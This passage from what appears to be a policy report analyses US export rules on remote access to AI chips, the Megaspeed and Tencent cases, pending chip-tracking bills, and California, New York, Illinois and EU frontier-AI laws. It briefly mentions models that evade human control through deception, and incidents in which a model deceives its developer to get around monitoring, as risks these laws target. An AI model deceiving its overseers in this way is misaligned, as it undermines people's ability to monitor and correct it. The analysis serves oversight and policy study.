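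If an American lab owns a cluster in Malaysia, BIS should learn from the monthly reports that chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) interprets the reporting duty as falling on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The new licence requirement does not oblige the lab to report a training run. Malaysia may collect more information than the United States. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

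The new rule mostly depends on who the customer is, but BIS made one exception based on what the customer does. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses posts on social media or products in an online shop. ByteDance, which built TikTok, could legitimately use the exemption. But a data center operator that can't see a customer's code may have to take the customer's word that the chips are being used to recommend videos and not to train a language model.

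### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

BIS now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. The headquarters rule of that year covered chips supplied "for an entity" based in an embargoed country. BIS now reads those words to include chips delivered to a data center in another country if a Chinese company is its main user, which BIS judges by a 50% test. On that reading, a Malaysian data center that rented most of its capacity to Alibaba should not have received the chips without a licence.

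Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the record supports the firm's view. BIS had advised since 2009 that computing services fell outside the EAR, and it didn't withdraw that advice in 2023. Under the warning signs of May 2025, sellers were supposed to ask about Chinese users, which gives BIS's claims some support. But the warning signs concerned prohibited end uses and did not describe an ordinary rental as illegal in itself.

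If BIS is right, the chips in those data centers got there illegally, and General Prohibition 10 could cover anyone who finances or services them knowing that. Nvidia seems to have taken the risk seriously. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data center operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

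WilmerHale questions more broadly whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access at all. The 2018 statute behind the EAR covers the movement of items, and renting chips remotely doesn't move any. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add this power, apparently because it thought the existing statute was not enough.

BIS can answer that it is licensing chips, not computing time. Export rules often depend on what a buyer will do with an item, and the new requirement works the same way when a supplier ships chips to a data center. This defence seems good for new deliveries, but it is weaker for chips that have been in the same building with the same owner for two years, when only the customers have changed. A court may have to decide whether a change of customers counts as a transfer.

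### Tencent in Japan and Megaspeed in Singapore

The best-documented rental is outside Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Measured by TPP, those chips equal about 34,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 85 days at 40% utilisation. Their combined TPP is also 45 times the new threshold. The licence requirement for data centers applies worldwide, so the provider would need a licence to keep supplying Tencent on this scale, even though Japan is not one of the five countries that BIS singled out.

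Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that operates mainly in Malaysia, is a more disputed case. It was spun off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

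The *New York Times* alleged that Megaspeed spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and either made them available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises the investigation and reports that Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

Of the two alleged activities, sending restricted chips to China without a licence would have been illegal throughout, while renting them out from Malaysia was generally treated as lawful until November 2026, provided that Megaspeed was entitled to have the chips. If its ultimate parent was in China, suppliers needed a licence for every shipment, even if the chips never left Malaysia. This is probably why US officials have examined who owns the company, an inquiry that Thairath Online reports, citing Bloomberg. Megaspeed's immediate parent,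 Swiftdata, is also based in Singapore.

The US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed parts of this account in a joint statement, which Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises. They said that they opened an investigation in 2024, that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

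On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive anything subject to the EAR. BIS will normally refuse the licences. The stated reason is a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting chips, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. This judgment about risk does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the company denies all the allegations. Singapore is checking whether Megaspeed broke local law, and Malaysia says it is monitoring compliance.

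The list also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Apex had lent money to Megaspeed through a Malaysian affiliate that pledged its business as collateral, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. The loan illustrates how checking only the name on a purchase order can miss a customer's interest in the hardware, though it does not by itself show that Alibaba controlled or used the chips.

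### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

According to IAPS, access to computing power equal to 670,000 H100s would increase China's supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%. IAPS cites King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article in the newsletter *The Substrate*. King wrote that even a modest share of US cloud compute "could" already be adding over 60% to China's total.

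That is an estimate of what is possible, based on an assumed share of a large pool rather than a count of contracts. IAPS treats the amount as hypothetical in an endnote, which begins "If China were to remotely access" this amount. But its main text gives the same amount as the minimum that China is "reportedly accessing", which is a stronger claim than King's headline supports.

The calculation has two steps:

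rented compute = US cloud compute × share used by Chinese customers

increase = rented compute ÷ compute that China already has

The share in the first step is the weakest number. In a pool of 10 million H100-equivalents, for example, each percentage point would add 100,000 to the result. The pool is certainly large enough to supply 670,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google's own chips alone amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, so 670,000 would be a small share of all US cloud compute. But the size of the pool is not evidence of how much of it Chinese customers use.

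In the second step, an increase of 60% implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own. Other estimates are mostly higher.

| Estimate of China's own compute | H100-equivalents | Increase from 670,000 rented |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the 60% figure | 1.1 million | 60% |
| Epoch AI, without smuggled chips | About 1.2 million | About 55% |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | About 2 million | About 34% |
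| ChinaTalk | About 2.8 million | About 24% |

The two Epoch totals follow from the proportions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch's central estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its similarity to the rental figure is coincidental, and the smuggled chips are physically in China. The 60% figure looks about right if China's total excludes the smuggled chips and too high if it includes them.

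ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the highest total, which it estimates from Chinese demand with a good deal of acknowledged guesswork. A total based on demand may also include some rented compute, which would make the comparison less exact.

The Tencent deal accounts for about 5% of 670,000, so Chinese companies would need about 20 deals of that size to reach the total. The chips would then draw around 0.9 gigawatts at the Colossus ratio, close to what SpaceX's two sites had in June 2026. Rentals spread over many countries could plausibly add up to that many chips, but the published contracts fall far short.

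The figure also doesn't measure rentals in Southeast Asia. King started from US cloud compute, but some of the region's chips belong to independent operators such as Megaspeed. A regional estimate would have to add those operators and leave out American companies' data centers outside the region.

Licence applications due by February 2027 may provide better numbers, since data centers that want to keep large Chinese customers will have to disclose those customers to BIS. But BIS doesn't normally publish applications. The public learned how many chips Commerce had approved for Tencent and Alibaba only because a House committee chair released the licensing records.

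## Bills in Congress on remote access and chip tracking

No statute clearly gave BIS power over remote access when it issued its November 2026 rule on rented chips. The Remote Access Security Act would give it that power. The Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at smuggling, would help the government check that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be. Neither bill had become law by 4 December 2026.

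Both bills concern foreign users or foreign places, so they do little about an American lab with its own data center in the United States. A chip registry, which researchers have proposed since at least 2023, would cover that lab too.

### Two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683) on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but that bill stalled in the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a narrower *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) (S. 3519) with two colleagues in December 2025.

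Both versions would amend the 2018 statute behind the EAR. BIS can already require licenses for exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the bills would add remote access to that list. But the House and Senate versions define remote access differently.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, and companies with a parent headquartered there |
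| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Finding by the Commerce Secretary | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

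Export law treats people as foreign if they are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, with an exception for refugees and similar groups. The House version could therefore apply to a French start-up or a Norwegian university. The Senate version applies to neither, but it is broader for American subsidiaries of Chinese companies because it applies its test to the parent company. The House version may not cover a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary, because an American subsidiary isn't a foreign person.

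The difference in which items the versions cover matters less for AI training, because advanced AI chips are already on the Commerce Control List. The list names the goods, software and technology that need a licence for at least some destinations. The House version would add everything else under US jurisdiction, including ordinary office software. In 2024 the House limited its earlier bill to the list.

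Because the Senate version uses the word "demonstrated", Commerce might have to wait for evidence that a use is dangerous before acting. The bill's examples of such uses include training models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or evade human control through deception. The last is an unusual concern for export law, which mostly deals with foreign armies and spies. The House version would let Commerce act on a risk that hasn't yet materialised, but the Secretary's judgment would be almost the only limit on a very wide power.

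Neither version would restrict anyone immediately. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, BIS would first have to write rules on which items need a licence and for whom, and on how it would judge applications. BIS could use the broad power in the House version to write a rule as narrow as the Senate's. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, reads the required finding of risk as a hint that the controls might not affect every cloud service. It adds that BIS could enforce such rules against both American and foreign companies.

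Cloud companies have built their compliance work on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* warns that the bill could significantly disrupt that work. The November rule has already disrupted part of it, so this objection is now weaker for sales to large Chinese customers than for sales to others.

### Why IAPS wants more than IaaS

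The Senate version takes its definition of IaaS from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also defines two kinds of cloud service that leave the customer less control. In platform as a service (PaaS), the provider manages the operating system and programming tools, and the customer supplies the code and data. In software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, such as an email program or a chatbot.

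The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) considers the Senate's definition too narrow because a company can train a model on a managed platform without renting machines through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A Chinese lab that needed a licence to rent the machines could get the same computing power without one by using the platform. IAPS proposes adding platform as a service (PaaS) to the definition and naming managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

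The gap may be small today. Labs that train the largest models usually want to control their own software, so most of their rentals would probably count as IaaS. But a licence requirement would give providers a reason to avoid that label. A provider could install a training service on the same chips, sell it to the same customer, and argue that the Senate's definition no longer applied. IAPS has the stronger argument, since adding one clause would close the gap.

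Adding SaaS would be a much bigger step. A user in Berlin who types a question into an American chatbot is using software, and usually chips, over a network, and the House version appears to cover that. BIS could then control who abroad may use American AI models. In 2014 BIS advised that using a program in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of software. According to Latham & Watkins, that advice let the SaaS industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a potential export.

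Even so, IAPS sees a case for including SaaS if Congress sets clear limits. Commerce's letter to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was unclear about remote use, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access in its applications. A statute could settle such questions and give the government less reason to stretch powers meant for military intelligence.

### What the Act would add to the November rule

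The November rule applies to whoever supplies or holds the chips, and only when they are outside the United States. The Act would let BIS license the rental itself, which would help address the doubts WilmerHale raised about BIS's authority, at least for future rentals.

The Remote Access Security Act could also close the gap for a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster in an overseas data center. But both the Senate and House definitions of remote access also cover a cluster in Virginia if the customer logs in from Beijing.

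Neither version sets a FLOP threshold or requires anyone to report a training run. BIS could make reports a condition of a licence, but they would cover only customers who needed a licence.

### How to check where a chip is

The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given Commerce 180 days to require "location verification" on advanced chips. The sponsors later loosened this requirement. The text filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June, as an amendment to the defence bill, would have Commerce first study possible mechanisms, in consultation with the public, and develop incentives for companies to adopt them. According to Eastland in Bloomberg, the December version directs Commerce to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. An exporter might therefore be able to comply by accounting for its stock without locating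 each chip electronically.

The main duty would fall on chipmakers. They would have to track their advanced chips and notify the government if they suspected any had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

One method that supporters discuss is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

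maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a request. The chip can be at most 300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away.

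The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond within about a millisecond to a server in the same city to prove it had not crossed the border. Using several servers narrows the location further, but someone has to install and guard them.

### Security, accuracy and cost

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s and that let the government listen in. In 1994 an AT&T researcher exposed a serious design flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it. On this view, requiring a security mechanism in every AI chip would give hackers a new target.

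The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill does not require a backdoor. It quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring any mechanism that hinders the chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The clause answers the most serious concern, and the comparison to Clipper is loose because Clipper gave the government a way to listen to private calls, whereas a chip can answer a ping without revealing its owner's data. Some risk remains because any software that answers messages from outside can contain bugs, and some data centers keep their machines off the internet to avoid that risk.

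The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also doubts that location checks would be reliable at scale. A chip may fail to respond because it is broken, switched off or behind a firewall. If an exporter tracked a million chips and 0.5% were not responding at any one time, it would have 5,000 unexplained cases. The pattern of failures would help the exporter decide which cases to investigate. Unresponsive chips scattered over hundreds of sites probably need repair, while a whole shipment that stops responding would justify a site visit. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key would be harder to catch, because a machine in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China.

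Of the objections to the bill, cost has the least evidence on either side. The Standard says the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia but gives no figures. Nvidia and other companies had previously called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. That requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that its chips can't support tracking. A smaller chipmaker might still find compliance expensive. The government would also depend on sellers to report their own buyers, unless auditors could check the software themselves.

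Even perfect chip tracking would reveal only some Chinese use. It could have helped settle whether Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia, but Tencent's 15,000 rented chips in Japan would have passed every location check because Tencent had no need to move them.

### Whether remote access is in the defence bill

Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had cleared three chip bills for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. They are the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval the bills needed.

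The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*) on 26 March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By mid-July, senators planned to add all three bills to their version of the defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). The defence bill itself faced more opposition. The Senate failed to open debate on it in a 50–46 vote on 14 July, and the House passed its own version by only 219–206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

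Both chambers still have to pass the final package and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three bills, but Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act has provisions, backed by McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that a revised draft would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months. The two accounts may describe different drafts or different grades of chip.

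When Eastland wrote, remote access was likely to be in the defence bill, but the negotiators had not released the final text, so nobody outside the negotiations could confirm the wording. A ban limited to overseas data centers would not cover the Virginia case. A ban that applied only to Chinese companies would be narrower than the general power over foreign users in the House bill.

If the defence bill doesn't include the Remote Access Security Act's provisions, the Senate has little time to pass the Act separately, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In January 2026, Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might approve the Act by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that works only if no senator objects. If the Act lapses, its supporters will have to reintroduce it under the Democratic majorities elected in November.

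### Three labs under the two bills

The table covers the case where Congress passes both bills, BIS writes remote-access rules as broad as each version allows, and the Chip Security Act requires chipmakers to locate the chips they export.

| Lab | Remote access, House version | Remote access, Senate version | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lab with its own US data center | Not the lab itself, but possibly its foreign staff | Not covered | Not covered, because nobody exports the chips |
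| US lab renting abroad | Not the lab itself, but possibly a foreign subsidiary | Not covered | Chipmaker tracks the chips |
| Chinese-owned lab renting abroad | Covered | Covered if it rents IaaS | Chipmaker tracks the chips |

Neither bill is aimed at American labs with their own sites, but the House definition could cover some of their staff. Under that definition, a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who logs in to the lab's cluster in Texas is a foreign person using an item from another place, so BIS could in theory require a licence. Export law already has a similar concept, the "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS seems unlikely to use the power against ordinary lab staff, and the Senate version rules it out by covering only access from outside the country.

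If the American lab rents chips in Norway, the chipmaker could confirm that they are still there, but the government would not learn under either bill that the lab was using them or for what purpose. The lab could become subject to the House version if it rented through a Norwegian subsidiary, because the subsidiary is a foreign person, but the Senate version would still not apply.

For the Chinese-owned lab, the Act would overlap with the November rule. The rule already makes suppliers keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers. Suppliers must also warn the buyer that a later switch to restricted customers needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Under the Act, BIS could also require licenses for rentals below the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. A location check on the same chips would show only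 whether they were in the right building.

A Chinese company could also avoid renting by having its American subsidiary buy chips, install them in Virginia and let engineers in Beijing train models on them. A sale inside the United States does not normally need an export licence, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't apply. The House version could cover the engineers, since they are foreign and use a network. The Senate version probably would not, because the subsidiary runs its own machines and no one is selling a cloud service. Adding PaaS to the definition would not change this. To cover self-owned data centers, the Senate would have to drop the requirement that access go through a cloud service.

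### A registry of every advanced chip

A registry would track advanced chips regardless of the buyer's nationality, so it would cover a lab in Ohio as well as a data center in Malaysia. The maker would give each chip an identity number, and a government office would record who has it and where. Owners would report every sale, move and disposal.

Yonadav Shavit set out a detailed version in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on how governments could verify rules on large training runs. His scheme has three parts:

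- **Snapshots.** Software built into each chip occasionally saves a trace of the model in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
- **Training records.** The developer keeps enough information about each run to prove how it produced the model in the snapshots.
- **Chip tracking.** The government follows chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large run.

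Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a lab used 20,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden run, each random pick would have an 80% chance of missing the run. The chance that 21 picks would all miss is 0.8^21, or about 0.9%, so checking 21 chips would expose the run with about 99% probability, provided that every chip in the run had saved a snapshot.

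Shavit's scheme depends on a complete registry of chips. If the lab had bought the 20,000 chips without registering them, the inspector could check all 100,000 chips in the registry and find nothing. The registry would also fill a gap in the 2024 proposal that owners report their own clusters, because the government could compare an owner's report with the chipmaker's sales.

Two later proposals use chip tracking to limit AI development worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines tracking of chips, components and users with limits built into the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require countries to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take almost 500 years to perform 10^26 operations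 at 40% utilisation, so the threshold is clearly meant to stop people from combining small hidden clusters into a large one.

The closest that a bill in Congress came to a chip registry was the original Chip Security Act, which would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip. To turn that record into a full registry, Congress would have to extend it to domestic sales, which export law generally doesn't cover.

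Companies have already sold millions of advanced chips without a registry. The government could ask owners to declare their chips and check the declarations against invoices, but chips that have been resold several times would be hard to trace. The registry would also miss smuggled chips and those that China makes for itself. It would become more complete as labs replaced old hardware, which takes years.

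Ownership also doesn't reliably show who is using a chip. Under the Apollo deal, a finance company will hold title to hundreds of thousands of chips that SpaceX runs, and SpaceX rents other chips to Anthropic. A registry that listed only legal owners would send an inspector to the wrong company. It would need to name the operator, and perhaps each large tenant, which would mean frequent updates and more work for everyone involved. Even then, it would show who could train a large model, but not whether they had. Shavit's snapshots are meant to provide evidence of actual training, but they would require monitoring software on American companies' chips as well as exported ones. The security objection to the Chip Security Act is stronger here, because a snapshot contains information about a lab's most valuable property.

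The list would also be sensitive, because spies could use it to find every large cluster and competitors could use it to see how fast a lab is growing. Satellite images and securities filings already reveal much of this for the largest sites, so the added harm would fall mainly on smaller owners. The government could exempt anyone with fewer than, say, 1,000 chips, but a determined buyer could then stay under the limit by spreading its purchases among shell companies. Lowering the limit to prevent this would require more universities and small businesses to register.

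## State and EU laws that bind the developer wherever it trains

The bills in Congress mostly don't cover an American lab that trains in its own data center. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have instead put duties on the company that trains the model. These duties are the same whether the lab rents its machines, leases a campus or owns everything, including the power plant.

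These laws bind the developer wherever it trains, which removes the main gap in oversight through cloud providers. But the duties in each law have other conditions, and depending on the duty, they apply only if the developer has large revenue, releases its model, or sells it in a particular place.

Two of the four laws bind developers today. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

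The three state laws are similar. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version of March 2026 closely tracks California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with much of the same wording. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few commercial labs can ignore the laws.

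### The four laws side by side

The table draws on the text of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU column follows the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
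|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million a year for most duties | Same | Same | None |
| Trigger | Training, internal use, release or an incident, depending on the duty | Same | Same | Placing the model on the EU market, though the lab may have to notify earlier |
| Territorial link | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Stated only for the disclosure statement | Availability on the EU market |
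| What the lab publishes or files | Safety framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incident reports | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The same as New York, plus an audit report | Notification, incident reports, summary of training content, technical documents on request |
| Who can check | Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Independent auditor, emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission, through its AI Office |

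### What counts toward 10^26 operations

The states count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. BIS's 2024 proposal left this question open, so a lab could have argued that fine-tuning was a separate run. Abandoned experiments and customer traffic probably don't count, since the lab didn't use them to train that model.

The laws are less clear when two companies share the work. All three states add the revenue of a lab's affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it) to its own, but none has a matching rule for compute. Suppose a parent company and its foreign subsidiary each perform 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model. In New York and Illinois, a "person" can be a group acting in concert, so the two companies could count as one developer. California's SB 53 has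 no such definition. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required compute, so the two companies could argue that neither qualifies. California could answer that the parent initiated the training of the whole model and intended to use the full amount. This seems the better reading, but a court would have to confirm it.

Because affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, a lab can't avoid it by moving its research into a company that sells nothing. In January 2026, a month before SpaceX bought xAI, Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites would have counted toward xAI's total. But investment doesn't count as revenue, and a venture fund with a minority stake normally isn't an affiliate, so a lab that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing can stay below the threshold.

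### What the states require before and after release

A company becomes a frontier developer when it has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts it. A lab can therefore be covered from the first day of a run. If it also passes the revenue test, it is a "large frontier developer" and has to publish a safety framework. (Illinois delays this duty until 2028.)

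In the framework, the lab explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its unreleased model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or evading control.

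The lab mostly chooses its own methods, but it must then follow them and can be fined for breaking its own framework. New York's standard is slightly stricter because a lab must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

Large developers must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California a lab can set another reasonable schedule by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential. This reporting requirement is the most useful state duty for overseeing a lab that trains in secret, because it applies even if the model is never released. If a large lab trained a model and used it for a year to write software without ever selling it, the state would still receive summaries of any such assessments.

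Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a release report when it deploys a model, or before. The basic report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe any role that outside evaluators played. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, even a single customer under a private contract, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. None of the three acts defines "third party", and a lab could probably share a model with its own subsidiary without deploying it.

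All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the lab has good reason to believe an incident occurred. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm. The one exception is when a model deceives the lab to get around its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That could happen before any release. Theft of a model's weights is reportable only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk turns into harm.

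None of these documents has to include a FLOP count, the number of chips, the location of the cluster or the start date of training. The states use compute to decide who is covered, then require disclosures about risk. The BIS proposal of September 2024 would have required owners to report planned runs up to six months ahead, and no state requires anything similar.

From 2027, New York and Illinois will require a large developer to have a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must list the company's name, its offices in the state and its contacts. It must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer, or at least 50% of a listed one. It does not identify who owns or runs the developer's chips.

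### Who can check the labs

Under SB 53, a California lab mostly reports on itself. The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a data center or demand usage logs. The Attorney General enforces it by suing, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million or more at cloud prices, so the fine for one missing document would be at most about 1% of that cost.

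Employees may be a better check than fines. A frontier developer in California cannot legally punish staff who handle safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Staff who are punished anyway can themselves sue and recover their legal fees. Illinois also protects these employees, but New York's amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

New York created an office for the act within its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and it could plausibly use this power to ask for training compute and cluster locations without a new statute.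 The act's list of examples isn't exhaustive, though a lab might object that the legislature had in mind the two it gives, incident reports and safety frameworks.

Illinois went further and became the first state to require audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the state.

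The auditor checks whether the lab has followed the transparency section of the act. It has no express duty to measure compute, and the lab hires one only after accepting that it is a large frontier developer. A lab that wrongly put its biggest model at 9 × 10^25 operations would not hire an auditor. The state would need another source to catch the error, such as an employee or Epoch AI's cluster estimates from satellite images.

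California's legislature seems to have noticed this weakness. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider, among other factors, whether people outside the company can verify that a developer or model is covered.

### When the EU's two-week clock starts

The EU regulates any general-purpose AI model on its market. The European Commission's rough test for such a model is 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, images or video. Stricter rules begin at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the AI Act presumes models above this level to have "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that can significantly affect the EU market.

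A provider of such a model has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test, so it covers many more models. It may change, because the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The second condition matters more, because labs plan large runs in advance and can calculate the total before they start. For language models, a common approximation is:

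training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

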